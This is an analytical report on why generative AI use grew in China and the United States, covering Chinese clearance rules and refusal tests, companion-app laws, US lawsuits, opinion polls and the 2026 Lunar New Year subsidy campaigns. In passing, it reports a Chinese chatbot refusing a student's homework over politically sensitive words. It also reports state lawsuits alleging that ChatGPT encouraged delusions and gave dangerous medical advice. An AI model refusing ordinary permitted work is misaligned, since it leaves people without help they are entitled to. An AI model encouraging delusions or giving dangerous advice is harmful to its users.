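On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued opinions on AI agents jointly with the national planning agency and the industry ministry. The central government uses such opinions to tell officials and companies what it wants, and usually leaves the detailed rules for later. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation.

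The nineteen scenarios are uses of agents that the government wants to encourage. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) groups them into scientific research (two), industry (five), consumption (three), public welfare (four) and social governance (five), which includes courts and city planning. One consumption scenario combines online shopping, navigation, bill payment and office work, another covers culture and tourism, and the third covers customer service and robots for housework and care. None of the nineteen has a deadline or budget, and most begin with verbs such as "develop" or "explore".

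Companies may care more about how strictly the government plans to regulate each use. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinions call for self-assessment, reporting and supervision by platforms. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide what agents may do and can require filing, testing and product recalls. In every case, users must keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

An agent that orders dinner is hard to place in this scheme because it does an everyday chore but also spends money. The opinions don't make clear which treatment applies to it or who bears the loss if it orders the wrong thing. Geopolitechs describes the general approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and the opinions did appear two months after the rush to install OpenClaw.

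### Clearing a chatbot for launch

China's general rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public and require clearance for any that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes any general chatbot.

1. It works out which procedure applies. A company with its own model files with the CAC. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed only needs to register the app with the local office, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains.
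2. It checks the training data. Tech Jacks Solutions, which summarises the current pass marks, says that people must review a sample of 4,000 items by hand. The company also runs technical checks on 10% of the data, and more than 98% of that sample must pass.
3. It tests the answers. At least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It puts 300 of them to the model, which must refuse at least 95%.
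4. It submits a safety assessment with its filing and waits for the regulator's decision.
5. After launch, it displays the model's name and filing number and labels AI-generated content, as Beijing Daily's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reminds providers. It must also keep moderating content and handle complaints.

The tests come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants clearance in practice has to follow it. An earlier version from 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, listed more than 30 risks. These included widely recognised ones, such as bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, as well as risks in how a chatbot answers questions about China's political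 system and history. To limit excessive caution, it also allowed a model to refuse no more than 5% of the ordinary questions it should answer.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They added 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October. Since February, registrations have nearly doubled while filings have grown by 56%, so registration, the lighter procedure, is becoming more important. The CAC publishes the services that pass, but not how many fail or how long companies wait, so its data don't show how much the process slows companies down.

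Some companies evidently launch without clearance. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially those with many users or illegal content. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, over six times the number of filed and registered services combined. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to removal, and some of the products may be very small, but the figure suggests that many reach the public before a regulator looks at them.

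### Companions, children and giveaways

Since 15 July 2026, China has had separate rules for AI that imitates a person and offers a continuing emotional relationship (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other humanlike services. Providers must try to identify minors and move them to a mode with time limits and parental controls. They must also avoid encouraging dependence, make it easy to leave a conversation, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be in danger.

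A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so removal from app stores or suspension of the service is a bigger threat to a large company. Criminal law can also apply. Chambers cites the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content that its AI generated.

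These rules leave out question answering, work assistants and education, so they don't cover the most common uses of AI. They require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but the average visit to an AI-native app lasts about two minutes, so few people will see it. The rules could matter much more for the sizeable minority who use AI for companionship.

The market regulator also intervened on 13 February 2026, during the New Year giveaways, when it demanded that Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance's Douyin and other internet companies keep their promotions in order. The Wire China connects the demand to the government's campaign against "involution", price competition so intense that it harms a whole industry. The government was asking companies to use more AI while discouraging one way they attracted users. The demand came four days before the holiday, and user numbers still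 grew afterwards.

### Why ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are absent

*Between Regulation and Accessibility* (Xie, Li and Cheng, 2025) attributes the absence of foreign chatbots in China to Chinese censorship and network blocks, but American companies also keep their products out. OpenAI did not open ChatGPT to users in mainland China when it launched in November 2022, nine months before China's generative AI rules took effect. In July 2024 it began blocking developers there from using its models. Anthropic and Google also keep their assistants out of mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

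Both sides would have to change their policies before an ordinary person in Shanghai could sign up for ChatGPT in the usual way. The American companies would have to lift their own restrictions, get Chinese clearance and offer a chatbot that answered political questions as the authorities require, and China would have to remove its network blocks.

Xie and colleagues interviewed 15 undergraduates at one of China's most prestigious universities in July and August 2024. All of them had used Chinese chatbots, which were easy to access and often available inside apps such as WeChat. ChatGPT took more effort to access. Some students bought a VPN, which routes traffic through another country, and others borrowed accounts or paid intermediaries. One student lost access when she broke up with the boyfriend studying abroad whose account she used. Another wondered whether the services classmates bought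 on social media really provided ChatGPT.

Five of the students paid for ChatGPT, including one who spent 19.9 yuan (about $3) a month to share an account with three other people. None paid for a Chinese chatbot. They tended to prefer ChatGPT for programming and English, and Chinese products for Chinese literature, philosophy and the compulsory politics courses. The restrictions could cause problems even in those subjects. One student's Chinese chatbot refused to help with homework that contained politically sensitive words.

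The researchers recruited these students through their own contacts, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how common such workarounds are in China. The interviews also took place before DeepSeek released R1. Still, they show that the barriers stopped some interested people. Two students, one in philosophy and one in medicine, had never tried ChatGPT because they had no VPN or foreign account. Both used Chinese chatbots, however, so a survey of AI use would count them as users.

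Keeping out foreign products may still have held back total use in China while the Chinese alternatives were weaker. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024. Those users alone made up about 27% of all US residents, while 17.6% of China's population used generative AI in December 2024. A year later the two countries were roughly level. We would expect this pattern if people in China had been waiting for a better product, but differences in income and office work could also explain the earlier American lead.

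### Consumer law in the United States

An American company can release a chatbot without filing it with anyone. Its legal risks mostly come later, from state laws, regulators and lawsuits.

Some US state laws resemble the Chinese companion rules. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to software if they might think otherwise, and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Users who suffer harm can sue. New York has required reminders for users of all ages since November 2025. Neither law requires approval before launch or bans virtual partners for minors.

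State attorneys general are also using more general laws. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

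Lawsuits can change a product without any new rule. Character.AI, an American companion app, stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after several families sued. The ban went further than California's law, which took effect weeks later. In this case, American lawsuits led to a restriction similar to China's, but only after the alleged harm.

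The United States has no general federal privacy law. A narrower federal law limits the collection of data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and many states have broader laws. People who tell a chatbot about a legal problem also have less protection than they might expect. A New York federal court held that attorney–client privilege did not protect documents made with a public AI platform, according to Merits & Tree's February 2026 issue. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft policy about manipulating the output of AI systems. Frontier-safety laws, such as the one Illinois enacted that month, address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and have little direct effect on everyday apps.

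None of this has visibly reduced American use. Microsoft's estimate for the United States kept rising after the California law took effect. The laws may have reduced companion use among teenagers, but the national estimate couldn't show that.

### Did use follow the rules or the products?

If government policy were the main cause of the growth in China's AI use, use should have risen fastest after the important policies. The table compares CNNIC's user counts with events in each half-year. The first figure starts from CNNIC's count of about 230 million users in June 2024.

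| Period | Users added in China | Main policies | Main products and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | About 20 million | More services cleared under the 2023 rules | Existing chatbots, such as Doubao and Kimi |
| First half of 2025 | 266 million | No new national target | DeepSeek's R1; Tencent adds it to Yuanbao |
| Second half of 2025 | 87 million | AI Plus targets, labelling rules, safety standard | Alibaba relaunches Qwen |
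| First half of 2026 | Roughly 100 million | Order on promotions, agent opinions | New Year giveaways, OpenClaw |

Three quarters of the growth in 2025 came before the State Council set the AI Plus targets in August, and growth slowed afterwards. Cheung credits government policy with driving adoption in China in a heading of his report, but calls the release of R1 the turning point in the text. The dates fit the release of R1 better than they fit government policy.

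The number of cleared services doesn't explain the surge either. It rose from 64 to 302 during 2024, according to Cui (2025), yet few people started using AI in the second half of that year. It rose to 748 during 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026), which also reports a total of more than 1,500 large models. Many of those models are for use inside companies, so the difference between the two numbers is not a count of blocked chatbots.

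Half-yearly totals can't isolate the effect of DeepSeek because Doubao was improving at the same time and, according to Cheung, a price war was making models cheaper for developers. Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder and other executives in February 2025, and many local governments began using DeepSeek's models, which must have encouraged some people to try them. But DeepSeek had already become popular by then, so official support probably amplified the surge rather than starting it.

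Long-term state support plausibly explains why China has good AI companies, but it can't explain why use jumped in one particular half-year. Targets and subsidies may take years to work. AI Plus dates from 2024, but Chinese governments had supported AI research and computing long before that, which may have helped companies build the products that later attracted so many users.

### Slower launches or clearer rules

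Apple offers the best evidence that Chinese rules delay products, because it sells the same phones in both countries. Its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, came out in the United States in October 2024. They received Chinese approval only in July 2026, reportedly with Alibaba and Baidu as local partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In mid-October they were still unavailable in mainland China (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). A further filing in November added tablets and laptops (Yicai, 2026, *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*).

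The approval process accounts for only part of Apple's delay, because the company also had to find partners and adapt its software to their models. Chinese companies have also had to wait, though generally for less time. Baidu presented its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the new rules had taken effect and nine months after ChatGPT's release.

People who think the rules help can cite the registration procedure. Once DeepSeek or Alibaba has cleared a model, thousands of smaller companies can build on it without repeating the tests on the training data. Developers also know from the pass marks what standard to meet. An American company has no such checklist and may learn only from a court, years after launch, that its safeguards were inadequate.

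This argument is about clear rules versus unclear ones, so it doesn't show that products reach people faster under China's rules than they would with no approval process. American companies also have not waited for legal certainty. Meta, for example, launched Muse nationwide while the courts were still deciding what shopping agents may do on other companies' sites. Clear rules could matter more for agents that handle money, where a mistake is expensive, but China's opinions leave liability unsettled too.

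Approval rules also seem to have more effect on which AI products people use than on whether they use AI. An iPhone owner in Shanghai who was waiting for Apple Intelligence could download Doubao instead. The two-year delay therefore probably kept many people in China from using Apple's AI but kept far fewer from using AI at all.

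## Public attitudes as an explanation

In every major poll that covers both countries, people in China have a much better opinion of AI than Americans do. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) suggests that this trust could give Beijing an edge in its technological competition with the United States. The reasoning is that people who trust AI will try it sooner, use it more often and let it do more for them. Semafor was reporting on a poll by the public relations firm Edelman, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), which goes further and says that in China and Brazil "enthusiasm drives rapid adoption and experimentation". Edelman sells companies advice on AI, so it benefits if they believe trust matters.

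China and the United States have similar shares of AI users when measured against the same population, so there is at most a small difference in use for the big difference in trust to explain. Trust could still matter if it offsets some disadvantage in China, such as lower incomes, or if it affects what people use AI for.

### The polls

Edelman surveyed 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. Respondents described their feelings about the growing use of AI as resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic or passionate. Edelman's report counts the last two answers as "embracing" AI and the first two as "rejecting" it. By that count, 54% of Chinese respondents and 17% of Americans embraced AI, while 10% of Chinese respondents and 49% of Americans rejected it. "Reject" is a strong word for people who said they were hesitant. About half of the Americans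 were at least comfortable, which is close to the share who use chatbots.

Another common claim is that more than 85% of Chinese people, but fewer than 45% of Americans, see more benefit than harm in AI. It comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which used data from the polling company Ipsos. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos provided the Chinese figures but may not have published them.

A larger study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne covered 47 countries. The Star's *The East-West AI divide* reports that 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans in the study thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. A year later, China's state news agency, Xinhua, was promoting what seems to be the same figure as "recent". Its article *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggests that the optimism comes from practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to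 rapid change.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Answer | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | October 2025 | 1,000 online per country | Enthusiastic or passionate about growing AI use | 54% | 17% |
| Edelman | October 2025 | As above | Trusts AI (top four points of nine) | 87% | 32% |
| Edelman | October 2025 | As above | "People like me" will be left behind by generative AI | 26% | 54% |
| Ipsos, via Stanford HAI | March–April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% |
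| KPMG and Melbourne, via The Star | Published 2025 | 48,340 online in 47 countries | Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% |

Ipsos and KPMG asked about nearly the same thing, but their results for China are at least 16 points apart. It is therefore unclear how much China and the United States differ, although the direction of the difference is clear.

The American results are better supported. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls that used random samples, and negative views outnumber positive ones in all five. In Pew's poll from June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll from March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite.

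Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds nervousness similar to Americans' in Canada, Australia and Great Britain. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall in Gallup's polling across 37 countries, but that Western countries were very worried. In the 2025 Ipsos poll, 59% of respondents worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. The Chinese and American figures are both far from that average, and China's is further from it.

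### Problems with the Chinese answers

Edelman warns that in countries where fewer people are online, online samples tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population. Its appendix puts China's internet penetration at 92%, but CNNIC puts it at 80%, so the bias may be larger than Edelman's figure implies. But it would have to be very large to explain the whole result. If Edelman's sample represented everyone online and nobody offline embraced AI, the Chinese share would still be about 43%, two and a half times the American share.

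Stanford HAI gives the same warning about the KPMG study, and adds that the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. The adjustment helps, but people who answer online surveys may differ from the rest of the population in other ways, such as being keener on technology. Roser excludes polls that anyone can sign up for. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew got 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

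Another problem is that Edelman's Chinese respondents report high trust in almost everything. When Edelman asked whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI, between 80% and 88% trusted each group on the list, including chief executives, journalists and online influencers. Among Americans, the share who trusted each group ranged from 27% to 71%. So the 87% trust in AI among Chinese respondents may partly reflect how people in China use a rating scale.

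Edelman also asked people to choose between two opposite predictions, so they could not agree with everything. In China 71% expected generative AI to improve most people's working lives, compared with 40% in the United States. Similarly, 73% in China and 33% in the United States expected it to reduce poverty rather than increase it. These gaps of 31 and 40 points are smaller than the 55-point gap in trust, but still large. Differences in how people answer surveys therefore seem to exaggerate the gap in attitudes but not to create it.

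Censorship is harder to adjust for. The Chinese government promotes AI, and some people may hesitate to criticise the technology to a stranger. Edelman asked respondents in the other four countries, but not in China, whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI. Admitting distrust of a chatbot is surely less risky than admitting distrust of an official, so caution probably matters less here than in political polls, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

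A pollster could measure distrust of AI with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I do not trust AI". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so no one has to admit to distrusting AI. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who distrust AI.

People may also mean different things by trust. The Star reports that some Chinese parents let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not permit anything harmful, so their confidence is in the regulator. In the Ipsos data, only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Two people with the same opinion of a chatbot's answers could therefore respond differently when asked whether they trust AI.

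Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which is asking about AI in more than 140 countries, may provide better data. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question people easily understand in one country can confuse them in another.

### Fear of missing the last bus

*China's Last Bus*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that much of this apparent optimism is fear. The argument starts in the 1990s, when the government exposed state-owned companies to the market and let many of them shrink or collapse. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. Many lost more than their wages, because their employers had also provided housing, medical care and pensions.

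Meanwhile the southern coast was growing rich, and many people concluded that those who failed to adapt had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. Asterisk's later examples include learning English, learning to code, the introductory AI courses that more than 250,000 people paid for in 2023, and OpenClaw.

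On this reading, people may call AI beneficial, as they do English, because they think they need it to get ahead, whether or not it does much for them. A survey question about trust or benefits can't distinguish this from real approval. Asterisk accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, and that one person can feel both enthusiasm and the need to get ahead.

Several people interviewed in the OpenClaw queues talked about falling behind, which fits this account. So does one of Edelman's results. Among Chinese respondents who trust AI, 85% agreed that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not". This group is so large that at least 74% of all Chinese respondents must have agreed. In the United States, 48% of those who trust AI and 67% of those who distrust it agreed. Many people in China evidently trust AI and also feel they have no choice about it, although some of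 the 85% may again come from a habit of agreeing.

Answers to Edelman's question about being left behind point the other way. Respondents chose between two predictions, and Americans were twice as likely as Chinese respondents to choose the one in which people like them would lose out. Even in the poorest quarter of the Chinese sample, only 36% chose it, compared with 47% in the richest quarter of the American sample.

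This weakens Asterisk's argument but doesn't refute it, because someone who already uses AI may expect to do well and still be terrified of stopping. It would be better to ask people who use AI what they think would happen to them if they stopped.

Hope and fear would both lead people in China to try AI, so which reading is right may not matter much for the number of users. It could matter for whether they keep using it. A person who installs an agent out of anxiety has little reason to keep it once it proves useless, and interest in OpenClaw did fade within months.

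### Did trust come before use?

If trust were the main thing holding people back, use should have followed it closely. It didn't in either country.

Most Chinese people apparently trusted AI long before they had a product they wanted to use. In November 2023, 78% of Edelman's respondents in China said they trusted AI. The figure was 72% in the firm's 2025 Trust Barometer, according to Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S*. Yet only 17.6% of the population used generative AI at the end of 2024, by CNNIC's count. That share more than doubled over the next year, and trust rose too, to 87% in October 2025.

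In the United States, trust hardly changed while many more Americans began using AI. It was 30% in November 2023, 32% in the 2025 Trust Barometer and 32% in October 2025. General opinion of AI got worse. When Pew first asked in 2021, with slightly different wording, Americans who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one.

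If the two polls are comparable, at least a third of American chatbot users don't trust AI, since 49% of adults use chatbots and 32% trust AI. People can doubt a chatbot's answers, or worry about what AI will do to jobs, and still want help with an email.

Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2025) also calls trust "the conduit to AI adoption", because 43% of Americans who trust AI embrace its growing use, compared with 3% of those who distrust it. But Edelman measures embracing AI as a feeling, and its statistical analysis of what drives adoption also predicts enthusiasm rather than use. It is not surprising that people with one favourable attitude to AI tend to have another. Fortune (2025) more accurately describes the result as a link between trust and acceptance.

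The reasons people give for avoiding AI are better evidence. Among Americans who use AI less than once a month, 43% told Edelman that they did not trust the technology, and 44% worried about data privacy. In China, only 5% of such infrequent users cited distrust, while 23% said they had no opportunity to use AI. If half of American adults rarely or never use AI, distrust could be keeping up to about a fifth of all adults from using it more. The real effect is probably much smaller, because respondents could give several reasons, and about a third of the infrequent users said they had no need for AI. Still, American use would probably be somewhat higher if Americans trusted AI more.

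Trust could also be a result of use. Semafor attributes Chinese enthusiasm to how common AI already is in daily life. In Edelman's American sample, 58% of people who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas trusted AI, compared with 21% of those who said it had made no difference. Good experiences may have built that trust, but people who already trusted AI may also have been quicker to credit it with helping.

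The American trend suggests that use alone does not build much trust, since average trust did not change as millions of people started using AI. But users may have become more trusting while everyone else became more hostile. Asking the same people about trust and use every few months would show which changed first, and Pew could do this with its standing panel.

### Tasks that need more trust

Attitudes probably matter more when a mistake can do real damage, such as when an assistant has access to a bank account, than when it is harmless, such as a bad answer about a film.

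Edelman asked people whether they could see themselves letting AI handle important tasks in the near future. Averaged over the five countries, 66% of those who trust AI would be comfortable letting it make major purchases, compared with 12% of those who distrust it. The figures were 67% and 11% for managing money, and 67% and 12% for healthcare.

If those averages applied within each country, and people who neither trust nor distrust AI answered like those who distrust it, about 59% of people in China and 29% of Americans would let AI make a major purchase. This calculation is rough, but it shows how the two countries could have similar numbers of AI users and very different numbers willing to use an agent. The American estimate is in line with other polls. For example, Tinuiti found that 20% of adults trusted AI to make purchases, and YouGov found that 68% distrusted AI acting on their behalf.

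However, what people say they would allow is a weak guide to what they do. A month and a half after Meta launched its agent Muse, only about 2.6% of people in the United States and Canada were using it, far below the lowest of these estimates of how many Americans would let AI shop for them.

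## Product design, free access and subsidies as an explanation

The gap may also come from differences between the companies rather than their customers. American AI companies talk about building the best technology, while Chinese ones care more about getting people to use their apps all the time, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026). Brookings similarly describes the United States as racing to build AI that matches human abilities, and China as racing to make AI efficient, widely adopted and part of physical products.

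People often call this a difference in product culture. The idea is testable if "product culture" means what companies choose to build, how fast they release it, whom they build it for and what they charge.

### The Lunar New Year campaigns of 2026

Chinese people traditionally give each other cash in red envelopes at Lunar New Year, and technology companies have long given away digital ones. In 2026, when the holiday fell on 17 February, they used them to promote AI. Baidu began on 26 January with a budget of 500 million yuan, and Tencent followed on 1 February with 1 billion. Alibaba then pledged 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) from 6 February (Reuters, *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push*, 2026).

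Alibaba gave Qwen users vouchers worth 25 yuan ($3.60), enough for a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee, according to The Information. People had to order through the chatbot to use them. Tencent and Baidu mostly ran lotteries. An AFP report on SpaceDaily put the typical cash prize at a few cents, although Tencent's top prize was 10,000 yuan and Baidu's prizes included iPhones. Users could earn extra draws by chatting with the assistant. ByteDance became a partner of the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve gala, one of China's most-watched programmes. It gave Doubao users 100,000 gadgets, including humanoid robots and 3D printers, and cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan.

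The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated the total cost at more than 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). Alibaba probably spent far more than it had pledged. Morgan Stanley estimated the cost of its vouchers alone at 5 billion yuan by multiplying about 200 million orders by 25 yuan, which assumes that every order used a full voucher.

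The table combines Morgan Stanley's spending estimates with daily user counts from QuestMobile.

| App | Owner | Cost in yuan | Daily users before | Peak in February | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | About 1.5 billion in prizes, plus other costs | 84 million | 144.5 million | 181 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Over 5 billion | 17 million | 73.5 million | 29 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 1 billion | 7 million | 40.5 million | No figure |
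| Wenxin | Baidu | 500 million | No figure | 0.8 million | No figure |

The table understates Baidu's result. It counts the separate Wenxin app, but the campaign promoted the assistant inside Baidu's main app, according to Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation. Baidu said the assistant's monthly users had quadrupled by 10 February.

More than half of Qwen's orders were for drinks, including 55 million cups of milk tea, 35 million of fruit tea and 11 million of coffee. The Wire China collected videos of baristas trying to keep up.

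The companies also wanted to reach older people and those in smaller cities, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). They had more success in smaller cities. Nearly half of the orders placed through Qwen's AI came from county-level towns. More than 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features, but about 4 million people aged 60 or over placed orders, judging by a figure in iTiger's *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival*. That is about 3%, while people of that age make up more than a fifth of China's population.

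### How many users stayed

Subsidies create lasting use only if people stay after the gifts end. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, told Michigan Public that he was loyal to Doubao. He ordered one free milk tea through Qwen and never used Qwen again.

Early measures made Qwen look much better at keeping users than it turned out to be. Reuters reporters Pan and Goh wrote that, according to the tracking firm AICPB, Qwen had the strongest retention of the three big apps because it still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, after a peak of 30 million. But Alibaba had extended the vouchers to 3 March, so people still had a reason to open the app. Monthly figures were no better a test of retention. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) found that Qwen grew fastest between January and March, when a single free tea was enough to make someone a monthly user.

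QuestMobile's September figure is a better test, although its February peak for Qwen is more than twice AICPB's. Qwen had gained 56.5 million daily users by its peak, but in September it was only 12 million above its starting point, so it kept at most about a fifth of the increase. Even if the campaign brought in all 12 million, Alibaba paid more than 400 yuan (about $60) for each. The true cost per user was probably higher, since AI use in China was growing anyway.

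Yuanbao lost almost all of its gain within weeks. Doubao kept some of its new users and has since grown well past its February peak, but most of that growth came long after the gala, so it is hard to attribute to the gala.

Average time per user also fell during the giveaways. Qwen's dropped from 6.3 minutes a day to 3, which fits people redeeming a voucher and leaving. Doubao's fell only from 10.2 to 8.7 minutes.

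Daily user totals can't show whether the same people stayed, because new users may replace those who leave. Measuring retention means following a group of new users and counting how many still use the app after a set period, such as 30 days. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese news, puts retention at 12–13% for the holiday campaigns but doesn't name its data source. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* says only that retention fell far short of expectations.

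The companies had reason to hope for more. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, told Michigan Public that Alibaba and Tencent fought a similar battle over payment apps a decade ago, which greatly boosted online shopping. But a payment app becomes more useful as more friends and shops use it, and someone who has linked a bank card has little reason to leave. These advantages are much weaker for a chatbot, and Li could go back to Doubao without losing anything.

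The campaigns don't seem to have attracted many first-time AI users either. By CNNIC's count, China gained only slightly more generative AI users in the first half of 2026 than in the half-year before. If growth would otherwise have continued at the same pace, everything new in 2026, including the giveaways and OpenClaw, added little more than 10 million users.

ByteDance now gives away more of the product itself. In October it offered new users of Doubao's computer version a free 30-day plan and let anyone earn extra credits by checking in daily, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包：新用户可免费领取30天体验套餐* (2026). These offers are more likely than a free cup of tea to show people what the assistant can do, but rewarding check-ins also raises the count of daily users, whether or not they do anything useful.

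### Voice, companions and devices

Fortune (2026) attributes ByteDance's success with users to product design and consumer experience. Doubao has features that suit people who don't want to type, including free voice and video calls. Students and older people make up a large share of its monthly users, according to Huxiu.

American companies have built much the same features. ChatGPT has a free voice mode, and in May 2025 Google began letting anyone with the Gemini phone app point a camera at something and talk about it for free. OpenAI has let people use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, and that December it opened a toll-free number that Americans could call from any phone, even a landline, to talk to ChatGPT. ByteDance's advantage with older people may come more from promotion, since no chatbot company in the United States has had anything like the New Year's Eve gala.

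Companionship features differ at least as much among American products as between American and Chinese ones. Doubao appears inside Douyin as a contact people can message, much as Meta AI does in Instagram. Elon Musk's xAI added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025, including a flirtatious anime character. OpenAI has been more careful with teenagers. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes training the model to avoid romantic role-play with users who appear to be under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

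China has a better claim to be ahead in devices. Brookings mentions voice assistants in cars from Nio, XPeng and BYD, and smart glasses from Alibaba, Xiaomi and Huawei. It also says several Chinese companies had put agents on phones when Apple had not and Google had only just begun. But the best-known of these phones, ByteDance's, soon lost access to WeChat, so its early release did not give people a working agent for everyday chores. Brookings leaves out Meta, which has sold glasses with an AI assistant since 2023.

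### What free users get

ByteDance introduced a paid version of Doubao in June 2026 and promised to keep search, writing, image generation, and voice and video chat free, according to Sixth Tone's *Bot for Profit*. OpenAI removed its limit on free text chats in August. The table compares the two free versions. The details for Doubao date from June and come mainly from 极点商业's *豆包专业版上线* (2026) and 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026). Those for ChatGPT come from Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

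| Feature | Free Doubao | Free ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Doubao 2.1 Turbo; paying users get 2.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its family |
| Text chat | Included | Unlimited, with safeguards against abuse |
| Voice | Voice and video calls | Voice, with limits and a smaller model by default |
| Pictures | Images and video, with limits | Images, with limits |
| Longer research | Included | Included, with limits |
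| Agent tools | A trial allowance for office tasks | Limited use of Codex (for programming) and Work |
| Cheapest paid plan | 68 yuan a month (about $10) | $8 a month |

Anyone with a phone can get simple questions answered for free in either country, so the price of basic chat can't explain much of any difference in the share of people who use it. Doubao offers somewhat more video for free, and ChatGPT may show advertisements below its answers, but neither difference is likely to determine whether someone uses AI at all.

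Free access mattered more in January 2025. DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, free to everyone, while OpenAI kept its comparable models for paying customers. That probably contributed to the surge in Chinese use. OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1's release.

Some users doubt that the free version of Doubao will stay as good. Li Si, a 20-year-old student, told Sixth Tone that it had become slow and had started to forget things within ten minutes. That was shortly before the paid plans arrived, but her experience doesn't show that ByteDance weakened it on purpose. He Xin, a student and former ByteDance intern, thought the company would be "shooting themselves in the foot" by making the free product worse.

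### Whom American companies build for

The claim that American AI companies neglect ordinary consumers has some support. Anthropic concentrates on businesses and programmers. OpenAI released its dots agents to paying customers first and still limits free users' access to its agent tools. Alibaba, by contrast, gave away tens of millions of cups of tea, which could suggest that American and Chinese AI companies target different customers.

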